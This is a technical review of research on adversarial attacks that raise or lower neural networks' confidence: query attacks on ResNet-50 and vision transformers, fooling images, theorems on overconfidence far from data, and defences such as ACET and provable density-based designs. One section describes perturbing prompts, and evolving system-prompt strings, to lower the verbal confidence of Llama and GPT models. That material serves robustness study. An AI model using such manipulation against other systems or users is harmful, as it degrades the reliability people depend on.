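The underconfidence and overconfidence attacks of Obadinma and colleagues separate the directions. If k is the class that the network predicts for the original picture, and p the probabilities it gives to the altered one, the attacks minimize

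underconfidence: p(k) − the largest probability of any other class

overconfidence: 1 − p(k)

The main version uses Square Attack, the random search method mentioned earlier. Each round, it changes a randomly placed square of the picture, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the objective has fallen and the predicted class is still k. It stops when the objective is below 0.01 or after 1,000 rounds. An underconfidence attack therefore succeeds when the top two classes are within one percentage point of each other, and an overconfidence attack when confidence exceeds 99%.

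Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. They used 500 test pictures each from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and a collection of German traffic signs. They attacked three trained copies of each network with an L∞ budget of 0.05.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | After lowering | After raising | Mean queries to lower | Mean queries to raise |
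|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 99.6% | 74 | 16 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 93.6% | 60.5% | 99.2% | 334 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 99.8% | 198 | 12 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% | 97.4% | 119 | 525 |
| Transformer, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 82.5% | 53.6% | 88.1% | 326 | 52 |
| Transformer, traffic signs | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 97.6% | 170 | 95 |

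Accuracy is the same before and after the attacks. Mean confidence falls much further than it rises, but this is weak evidence that lowering it is easier, because a network that starts at 91.6% can gain at most 8.4 points and can lose more than 40 before the top two classes tie. The underconfidence attack also doesn't need to push confidence far below 50%, since it succeeds as soon as two classes are equally probable. Confidence on CIFAR-100 would reach its theoretical minimum of 1% only if all 100 classes were equally probable.

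The overconfidence attack sometimes improved calibration. ResNet-50 was right on 96.6% of Caltech-101 pictures but had a mean confidence of 93.6%, so raising its confidence brought confidence closer to accuracy, and the expected calibration error fell from 3.5 to 2.8 points. The attack is still harmful because it also raises the confidence of wrong predictions, which are too few to affect the average much.

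Obadinma and colleagues also combined the attacks as ACE does, lowering confidence on right predictions and raising it on wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, this increased the calibration error of ResNet-50 from 5.2 points to 60.6. Lowering confidence on every picture increased the error to 54.0, while raising confidence on every picture increased it to only 12.4. Most of the combined attack's effect therefore came from lowering confidence, as expected when 88% of the predictions are right.

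The white-box version, which uses projected gradient descent with ten steps, was weaker on CIFAR-100. It lowered ResNet-50's mean confidence to 74.7% in one attack and raised it to 95.1% in the other. The researchers attribute this to the rule against changing the predicted class. Large gradient steps tend to cross the class boundary, so the attack has to reject them. To avoid this, they discarded part of each step's changes. Discarding 95% worked best for lowering confidence, and 20% for raising it. The rule hardly restricts an attack that raises confidence, because it moves the image away from the boundary.

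Attacks that lower confidence also transfer to other networks. Obadinma and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 pictures to lower the transformer's confidence, and the same pictures lowered ResNet-50's confidence from 91.6% to 78.0% with the random search and to 72.9% with the gradient attack. They didn't test whether overconfidence attacks transfer, because confidence had so little room to rise.

### Why the average number of queries can mislead

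In five of the six pairs in the table, raising confidence took fewer queries on average than lowering it. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that suppression is easier, because the two attacks had to change confidence by very different amounts. Many predictions probably started above 99%, so the overconfidence attack did not need to raise them further. Its median was a single query in four of the six pairs. The underconfidence attack had to lower those same predictions to a near-tie.

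The transformer on CIFAR-100 is the exception. Successful attacks took a median of 511 queries to raise its confidence, more than four times as many as to lower it.

The average query counts also seem to leave out failed attacks. For the transformer on Caltech-101, raising confidence took 52 queries on average, but mean confidence afterwards was only 88.1%. If each failed attack had counted as 1,000 queries, no more than about 5% of attacks could have failed. The other 95% would have ended above 99% confidence, so mean confidence would have been at least 93%. The published averages therefore probably understate how hard it is to raise confidence when many attacks fail.

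### Equal steps from the same starting point

A fairer comparison starts both attacks at the same confidence and requires the same amount of change. Obadinma and colleagues selected all test pictures with a confidence within one percentage point of 90% or 80%, then tried to raise or lower each picture's confidence by ten points. Since confidence cannot reach 100%, the upward attacks from 90% aimed for about 99%. The table gives the mean number of queries, and its last row gives the change in margin that the same changes in confidence would require with two classes.

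| Network and data | 90%, down | 90%, up | Ratio | 80%, down | 80%, up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 36.5 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 39.4 | 225.6 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 11.7 | 98.5 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 2.0 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 883.7 | 44 | 8.8 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Transformer, Caltech-101 | 264.7 | 700.7 | 2.6 | 149.5 | 323.9 | 2.2 |
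| Transformer, traffic signs | 31.0 | 235.3 | 7.6 | 16.1 | 140.1 | 8.7 |
| Margin change, two classes | 0.81 | 2.40 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.5 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries in all twelve comparisons. The size of the gap is less certain, especially for the transformer at 90%. On CIFAR-100, raising its confidence took a mean and median of 883.7 queries, and its final mean confidence was 97.1%, short of the target. Only a few attacks may have succeeded, so the ratio of 44 is a poor estimate, although the failures suggest that raising confidence was difficult. On Caltech-101, the mean was 700.7 queries, with a standard deviation of 518.5 across the three copies of the network.

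### How much of the gap is arithmetic

With two classes, the margin at confidence p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Lowering confidence from 90% to 80% therefore takes a margin change of 0.81, while raising it from 90% to 99% takes 2.40. Even lowering confidence from 90% to 50% takes only 2.20.

When confidence is above 50%, lowering it takes a smaller change in the log-odds than raising it by the same amount, because the softmax curve flattens as it approaches 100%. A small change in the log-odds moves confidence by about p × (1 − p) times that change, where p is the current confidence. This factor is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Below 50%, which is possible only with three or more classes, raising confidence takes the smaller change. Going from 30% to 40% takes a change of 0.44 in the log-odds, while going from 30% to 20% takes 0.54. A wrong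 prediction with low confidence may therefore be easier to push up than down.

If the number of queries were proportional to the change in margin, raising confidence from 90% would take 3.0 times as many queries as lowering it, and raising it from 80% would take 1.5 times as many. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this accounts for the entire gap at 80% but only part of it at 90%, where the observed ratio is 4.3. It explains less of the gap on traffic signs, both for ResNet-50 at 90% and for the transformer at either starting point.

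The limited budget may explain part of the remainder. With ε = 0.05, the linear classifier's margin can change by at most 1.96. An attack that starts at 90% confidence can lower it to 56% but raise it only to 98.5%, so it can never reach 99%. A similar limit could make the last few percentage points slow or impossible to gain in attacks on deep networks.

Additional classes create another difference between lowering and raising confidence. Suppose a network has 90% confidence in its prediction and 5% in each of two other classes. Raising the logit of either other class by 1.25 lowers confidence in the prediction to 80%. Removing one of them completely would raise it to only 94.7%, so an attacker who wants to reach 99% by lowering the other classes' logits must lower both. The attacker could instead raise the predicted class's logit, but would have to raise it by 2.40.

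The search method probably matters too. Square Attack tries random changes, which may remove evidence for the predicted class more often than they add to it. This would fit the observation that unfamiliar inputs usually lower confidence. A gradient attack doesn't rely on chance to find effective changes, so it might show a smaller gap. Obadinma and colleagues report the matched comparison only for the random search, so this explanation is untested.

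The number of queries also doesn't measure how far the attack moved the picture. Square Attack makes changes close to the budget's limit, so even one successful square can use almost the full 0.05 on the pixels it covers. An attack that took 8 queries could have the same L∞ size as one that took 800. Measuring that distance would require finding the smallest ε that achieves each change in confidence. In the linear classifier, this would be 0.021 for lowering confidence from 90% to 80% and 0.061 for raising it from 90% to 99%.

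### Suppression in object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a score. It typically considers many candidate boxes and reports only those that score above a threshold. If the detector uses a separate sigmoid for each class rather than softmax, an attacker can therefore make an object disappear from the output by lowering its scores, without making the detector mistake it for something else.

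Suppose a box around a pedestrian has a score of 90% and the threshold is 50%. The attacker has to lower the box's logit by 2.20 but doesn't have to raise the score of any other class. If the threshold is 25%, the logit has to fall by 3.30.

Making a detector report an object that isn't there takes a larger change to a single box than hiding a real object does. If a box on an empty stretch of road has a score of 1%, its logit has to rise by 4.60 to reach 50%. However, the attacker only needs to raise one box and can choose the easiest. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker must suppress every box that would reveal them, including overlapping boxes that the detector would normally discard as duplicates. Hiding an object is therefore not necessarily easier overall.

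### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can give its confidence as part of its answer, for example "B, 80%". It generates this number as text, so the number may not match the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The softmax arithmetic above doesn't apply to it, because a model can write "99%" as easily as "80%".

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to a prompt could lower this stated confidence. They used multiple-choice questions from three datasets that cover medicine, common misconceptions and reasoning about general facts. The main tests used 200 questions from each dataset and two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Each model answered under four kinds of instruction:

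- give an answer and a confidence;
- reason step by step first;
- break the problem into steps and give a confidence for each, then an overall one;
- answer several times, so that the researchers could take the most common answer and average the confidences.

The attacks search for a version of the question that lowers the stated confidence but keeps the same meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. Two of them first measure how much the confidence changes when each word is removed, then alter the words that affect it most. One of these uses synonyms, and the other uses both synonyms and small spelling changes. Of the remaining two, one makes random typos and the other randomly substitutes, swaps and deletes words.

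Across both models, all datasets and all four kinds of instruction, the synonym attack lowered confidence by an average of only 5.8 points and the random word changes by 7.6. The random changes lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions, and the average drop on those was 17.6 points.

Confidence was easier to lower where it was already relatively low. On the questions about misconceptions, random word changes lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence from 87.1% to 83.1% when it was asked directly, and from 61.0% to 49.8% when it was asked for a confidence at each step. In a smaller test on two stronger models, the effects were similar in size, with average reductions of 4.2 to 4.7 points for Llama-3-70B and 4.8 to 6.6 for GPT-4o. These models all date from before 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

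Obadinma and Zhu also used an evolutionary search to find strings of words that each lower confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. These strings lowered the average confidence of Llama-3-8B by 10.3 points, and by 29.5 points in the most successful case, compared with 0.3 points for random words related to confidence. On GPT-3.5 the average reduction was only 1.6 points, although a version written in more natural language lowered confidence by 6.7.

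Unlike the attacks on image classifiers, these attacks were allowed to change the answer, and often did. With random word changes, the models changed an average of 42% of their correct answers and 74% of their incorrect ones. The largest changes in confidence occurred on questions where the answer also changed. But when Obadinma and Zhu tested attacks that gave priority to confidence alone, vulnerability did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed. This suggests that confidence does not fall only because the model has switched to an answer it is less sure of.

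The experiments only tried to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise it to have less room, because the models already state high confidence. The same ceiling limited the overconfidence attacks on image classifiers, but one can't infer from it how much effort a given increase would take. Stated confidence can be easy to change by other means, since adding phrases that explicitly told the models to change how they expressed confidence caused very large shifts.

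An attacker who wants confident errors from a language model may not need to raise its confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested models on text that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. The models' accuracy fell, but their stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone.

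## Do networks become certain or cautious far from their training data?

Hein and colleagues proved in 2018 that a ReLU network almost always ends up close to 100% confident in some class if every pixel value of an image keeps growing in proportion. Kang and colleagues found that confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs. The two findings are compatible because the theorem places no limit on pixel values, while the experiments used images with ordinary pixel values, and nobody had picked most of those images for the scores they would get. An attacker does pick images for their scores, and researchers have produced confident errors this way on meaningless images with ordinary pixel values.

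### Scaling an input without limit

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region no unit switches on or off, so the logits follow a single linear formula:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row of weights per class, and the vector a has one constant per class. Both differ from region to region. Convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling all fit this description, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant instead of setting them to zero.

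Hein and colleagues prove that if V never has two identical rows, then for almost any x, the probability of some class at the input αx approaches 1 as α grows.

1. The inputs αx lie on a ray that starts at the origin, which for images is a completely black picture. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot enter it again.
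2. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many borders. After the last one it stays in the same region for ever.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The class with the largest vₖ·x gains on every other class at a constant rate.
4. The constants aₖ do not grow, so the lead of that class eventually exceeds any limit, and softmax takes its probability to 1.

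Suppose a picture is already in its last region at α = 1, where the logits are 0.3α for cat, 0.1α + 2 for dog and −0.2α + 1 for fox. At α = 1 the network predicts "dog" with 70% confidence. At α = 10 cat and dog are tied at just below 50% each. At α = 20 the network predicts "cat" with 88% confidence, and at α = 40 with 99.8%. Confidence can therefore fall for a while, and the predicted class can change, before confidence grows as the theorem describes.

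The words "almost any" exclude inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth. Two identical rows could cause such a tie throughout a region, and the tied classes would keep sharing the probability. Hein and colleagues find such rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway, and know of no way to enforce them during training.

Dividing all logits by a constant is a common correction for overconfidence, but the network still becomes highly confident, only farther from the training data. In the example, dividing by 10 raises the α at which the network reaches 99.8% confidence from 40 to 310. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

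The factors needed were modest. Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 images of uniform noise for each of four networks and looked for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence on each image. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that is nearly flat for large negative values and nearly straight for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues point out that the theorem does not automatically extend to GELU networks. The shape of GELU suggests that a network would level off in one direction and diverge in the other, but the network they measured diverged in both. This is probably because the units have weights of both signs, so some of them grow whichever way the input moves.

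Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input to a common size, keeps everything after it within fixed limits, including the logits. Confidence then cannot approach 100% just because the input grows. Batch normalization does not prevent this rise in confidence, because it keeps the logits bounded only on the training data.

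But normalization may limit the logits only loosely. With 768 features, the normalized features have a length of about 27.7 before any learned rescaling. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7, which 32-bit arithmetic would round to 100% confidence.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced meaningless images, with normal pixel values, that networks classified with near certainty. They attacked LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, and AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet.

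The main method was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image so far for every class. In each round it picks one of these images, changes it at random and gives the result to the network. If the network assigns the new image a higher probability for some class than it assigned that class's current best, the new image replaces the old one. One version of the algorithm started from random noise and changed pixel values independently. The other evolved small networks of simple functions that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns.

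| Network | What evolves | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

A third method, gradient ascent, started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise one class's probability. The network classified the resulting images with 99.99% confidence, though they remained mostly unrecognizable.

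The AlexNet results depended heavily on the search method. The search that changed pixels individually could in principle produce any image, including all the patterned ones, and it ran for four times as many generations. Yet it reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Someone who had tried only this search might have concluded that AlexNet usually gave low confidence to meaningless images.

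For the same reason, a low average confidence over a region does not rule out confident errors there. Suppose one in 10,000 noise images gets 99% confidence and the rest get 50%, for an average of 50.005%. A researcher who samples 100 of them has a 1% chance of seeing a confident error, while an attacker who tries 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. Evolution and gradient ascent usually need far fewer attempts than random sampling because they build on each partial success.

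Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the patterned images would be recognizable, but the images often contained only a few features that distinguish the class from others, such as the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element lowered the confidence slightly. Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the borders between classes. The region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that contains training examples, and confidence can be high anywhere far from the borders, even where there are no training examples.

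The lowest scores were for dogs and cats, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so an image that raises the network's output for one breed may also raise it for others, and softmax then divides the probability among them. The other is that AlexNet saw more dogs and cats in training and was less overfit on them.

Some of the images also fooled networks that the search had not used. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both were more than 99% confident on only 6.1%. Averaging the outputs of three networks with different designs did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

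Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with fooling images as an additional class. On MNIST they repeated this for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still produced new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained ImageNet network also labelled 45 of 70 recognizable evolved pictures as fooling images, so it had learned to detect this style of picture, not just the unrecognizable examples.

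Fooling images still work on more recent networks. *SPOOF* (2025) repeats both kinds of evolution and finds that ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is the most susceptible. It reaches near-certain errors after far fewer queries than convolutional networks do. The theorem about unlimited scaling does not apply to ViT-B/16 because it uses layer normalization, so fooling images do not require logits that can grow without limit. The paper also introduces a simpler attack that changes few pixels. Retraining on fooling images only slightly increased the number of queries this attack needed.

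*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters real images to make them harder to recognize while the attacked network keeps giving the original answer. With the largest changes allowed, the attacked networks remained 100% accurate, but CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, recognized only 24% of the CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the ImageNet ones, where guessing would give 10%. With random noise of the same size, CLIP recognized 61% of the ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, noise reduced CLIP's accuracy more than the optimized changes did, so the size of the change does not explain what the network and CLIP each recognize.

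### How both findings can be true

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. Suppose such a network has two classes, and its logits for a familiar picture differ by 4, which gives 98% confidence. An unfamiliar picture of similar brightness produces a weaker signal in the later layers, as Kang and colleagues describe, and its logits differ by 0.2, which gives 55% confidence. Multiplying all the unfamiliar picture's pixel values by 20 raises the difference to 4 and the confidence to 98%.

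Both results are correct for this network. The formal analysis by Kang and colleagues limits inputs to a length of 1, so it compares familiar and unfamiliar inputs on the same scale. Hein and colleagues change only the scale of an input, not its direction. When a network does have biases, scaling up the input enough makes its signal outweigh them.

Images can't be scaled up much because pixels have a maximum value. A picture can become 20 times brighter without distortion only if its brightest pixel is at 5% of that maximum or less. If the brightest pixel is at half the maximum, the picture can become at most twice as bright, which raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.4 and confidence to 60%.

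Clipping pixel values gives an attacker more options because it changes the picture's direction as well as its brightness. Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise images by setting every value above the maximum to the maximum. At a factor of 8.1, this affects about 88% of the values, so most of the picture becomes white. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence. The theorem does not cover these images, but the procedure from its proof, followed by clipping, still produced confident errors within the normal range of pixel values.

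The same networks had lower average confidence on photographs from other collections than on their own test images. Those photographs were selected for what they show, while the scaled noise was produced by increasing α until confidence was high. Kang and colleagues' unfamiliarity score cannot separate the two cases. A simple discriminator would probably distinguish both a pencil sketch and an extremely bright noise image from the training data, although the sketch tends to lower confidence and the noise tends to raise it.

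The theorem applies more directly to inputs that have no natural maximum, such as an amount of money or a raw sensor reading. A faulty sensor that reports a value a thousand times too high could cause a confident error without any attacker.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to train the overconfidence away. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise and minimizes

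cross-entropy on real images + λ × average of ln(highest class probability) on noise images

The second term is smallest when all classes have the same probability. The weight λ was 1. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were uniform noise. The researchers blurred both kinds and stretched their contrast.

The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), applies the same penalty to the worst case near each noise image. Before each update, 40 steps of projected gradient descent change the noise by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence, and training then lowers the confidence on the changed image. The attack ran for 200 steps in the tests. The table gives mean confidence in percent after ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, in that order.

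| Test images | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 99.1 / 98.7 / 98.6 | 98.0 / 97.7 / 97.8 | 94.9 / 94.6 / 94.8 | 75.1 / 73.4 / 72.8 |
| Noise | 46.3 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 72.0 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 82.5 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 61.4 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 / 10.2 / 16.2 | 100.0 / 94.6 / 10.1 | 100.0 / 98.5 / 11.2 | 100.0 / 98.5 / 1.3 |
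| Adversarial examples from test images | 99.9 / 98.7 / 85.4 | 100.0 / 99.5 / 36.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 63.3 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 86.3 |

CEDA reduced confidence on noise to the minimum possible, but on three of the four datasets an attacker could still find a nearby noise image with about 95% confidence or more. Only ACET kept confidence low on both the original noise and the attacker's images. It barely affected accuracy, raising the error rate from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST and lowering it from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10.

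ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from real test images, although its training included none. The size of this side effect varied, and average confidence on these examples stayed above 85% for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

ACET reduced confidence less on realistic unfamiliar images that more closely resembled the training data. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, but the network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76.4%. The MNIST network's confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some of that confidence is reasonable, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

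These are ReLU networks, so the theorem still applies to them. After ACET, noise had to be scaled by a median factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST and 45.3 on CIFAR-10 to reach 99.9% confidence, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. When pixel values were clipped, no MNIST or CIFAR-100 image got more than 95% confidence, but 50.2% of the SVHN images did. Those images lie outside the neighbourhoods ACET had trained on.

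Such tests can also miss errors. On CIFAR-100, the attack on noise either reached 100% confidence or had no effect. This would happen if the network's confidence were so flat around some images that the attack had no usable gradient to follow. In that case, a stronger attack might succeed on those images.

### Designs with guarantees

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, replaced the test with a proof. Their design adds two density models to an ordinary classifier. One estimates how common an input is among familiar images, and the other how common it is in a large mixed collection of small images from the web. Call these estimates d_in and d_out, and let q be the probability that the classifier's softmax gives to a class. With K classes and equal weight on both models, the combined probability is

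(q × d_in + d_out / K) / (d_in + d_out)

If a classifier with ten classes is 100% confident, the combined confidence is 91% when the familiar density is nine times the other, 55% when the two are equal, and 10.9% when the familiar density is a hundredth of the other. Once the input is unfamiliar enough, the classifier's own overconfidence has almost no effect on the combined confidence.

Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves. Training keeps every curve in the second model at least twice as wide as the widest in the first, so d_in falls faster with distance and the ratio d_in/d_out goes to zero. Meinke and Hein derive two guarantees from this:

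- Beyond a distance from the training data that one can calculate, every class probability is at most slightly above 1/K.
- For a ball around any chosen image, one can calculate a limit that confidence does not exceed anywhere in the ball.

An attacker's search cannot get around the second guarantee. To test it, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and calculated the largest ball around each in which confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% for ten classes. Then they searched the same balls for confident errors in other networks, using 500 steps of projected gradient descent from 50 starting points. A search succeeded if it found an image with higher confidence than the median for real test images.

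On all five datasets, the attack succeeded for every noise image against an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks, and outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a large collection of other images. With outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, a real test image had higher confidence than an unaltered uniform noise image 98.8% of the time, but this fell to 0.0% when the noise was altered.

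ACET did much better. The search succeeded on none of the images for three datasets, on 3.0% for SVHN and on 3.5% for CIFAR-100. So ACET's low confidence on noise was mostly real, but a stronger search found exceptions. The design with the guarantee had no exceptions, but its error rate on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary network.

The guarantee does not prevent confident errors on photographs with small adversarial changes. Meinke and Hein checked that the balls around their noise images contained no training or test images. A slightly altered photograph is still close to the training data, where d_in is normally far larger than d_out, so the combined confidence is almost the same as the classifier's own. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a different design, in which a second network learns to distinguish familiar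 from unfamiliar inputs, but its similar guarantees also limit confidence in the neighbourhoods of unfamiliar images.

Another approach averages predictions over many possible values of the network's weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows for two classes that doing this in the last layer alone can control confidence far from the data. As the input grows, the average margin and its spread grow at the same rate. If the two are equal and the margin follows a bell curve, 84% of the possible networks assign the input to the same class, and confidence levels off at 84%. If the average is three times the spread, confidence levels off at 99.9%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that such networks can still be overconfident, though less so than ordinary ones.

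Rashid and colleagues instead add a class for unfamiliar inputs, in a method that they first released in 2023. An ordinary extra class is not enough, because its logit grows linearly like all the others and another class may grow faster. They therefore compute its logit from the squares of the features in the last layer:

extra logit = w₁G₁² + w₂G₂² + … + b, with every weight w positive

A squared term eventually overtakes any linear one as the input grows. For a single feature with value s, suppose the logit for "cat" is 2s and the logit for the extra class is 0.01s² − 5. The extra class has the larger logit only once s exceeds about 202.5. At s = 100, the logits are 200 for "cat" and 95 for the extra class, so the network is still practically certain of "cat".

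Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network with this extra class, confidence in the original classes does not approach 100% as the input grows. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually receives the highest score for almost every input, provided that the features keep growing. Neither theorem gives a distance at which this happens or applies to inputs close to a given image.

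Tests of the method used noise multiplied by 10,000 and six other sets of images, including photographs, clothing and ordinary noise. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, other images | CIFAR-100, scaled noise | CIFAR-100, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
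| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Density model on the features | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 |

Being cautious far from the training data is evidently separate from being cautious about ordinary unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure improved caution only on unfamiliar images, while the density model was perfect far from the data but weak on those images. The ordinary extra class did nearly as well as the squared one on unfamiliar images, and its 20.0% on scaled noise probably reflects one complete failure in five training runs. Rashid and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, and they leave training on adversarial examples to future work.

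Other fields have since adopted guarantees of this kind. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem that the estimated density of an input's features goes to zero as the input grows. The theorem requires the rows of the matrix V in each region to be independent. Otherwise, some inputs could grow forever while their features stayed the same, and the density would not fall. Like the theorems about the extra class, this theorem describes only the limit and gives no distance at which the density becomes small.

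## Does adversarial training turn confident errors into uncertain ones?

Adversarial training makes confident errors rarer, mostly by correcting them rather than by making them uncertain. Many of the remaining errors are still confident, especially when the attacker changes inputs by the maximum amount used in training. Against larger changes, the protection largely disappears. A variant that trains networks to have low confidence on altered inputs does better against several kinds of attack not used in training. Some networks, however, look robust only because their extreme confidence disrupts the attacker's search.

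### The min-max objective

Adversarial training alters real training inputs to fool the current network, then trains the network to give them their correct class. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the weights θ minimize the average worst-case loss:

ρ(θ) = average over inputs of [maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum, and ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

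Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident errors more than uncertain ones. With two classes, one error at 99% confidence adds as much loss as six or seven at just over 50%, so making the confident error uncertain reduces the loss more than correcting an error that is already uncertain.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, turn this into a bound. If an attacker can find a wrong class with probability p or more, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the worst-case loss on that input is at least −ln(1 − p). An average of ρ leaves room for only so many inputs like this:

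share of inputs with a wrong class at probability p or more ≤ ρ / −ln(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5, an attacker can cause errors at 99% confidence on at most 11% of inputs and at 90% confidence on at most 22%. The limit for errors of any confidence is 72%, which Wu and colleagues show cannot be tightened without further assumptions. A network that is only moderately good at the training objective may therefore make many uncertain errors but few confident ones. However, the bound depends on the average loss on new inputs, and training lowers only an estimate of that loss, based on a limited number of examples and an imperfect search for adversarial inputs.

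The linear classifier used earlier illustrates how training could lower confidence. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues write the worst-case loss exactly:

ln(1 + exp(ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − margin))

For that classifier and ε = 0.25, the loss is 5.8 and confidence in the wrong class is 99.7%. Dividing the weights and bias by four reduces the loss to 1.66 and the confidence to 81%. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the weights, even if it cannot find a better direction for them.

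Larger weights have the opposite effect on an input that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The input's worst-case margin is positive, so larger weights lower its loss, as in ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore favors low confidence on inputs where the network still fails and high confidence on inputs where it succeeds, although the same weights determine its confidence on both.

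### How confident the remaining errors are

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to the loss on each original digit and the loss on a version altered by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the mean confidence of the errors fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. The normally trained network had misclassified at least 68% of the attacked digits with more than 90% confidence. After adversarial training, that share was at most 17.9%, the total error rate. The researchers still considered the remaining errors highly confident.

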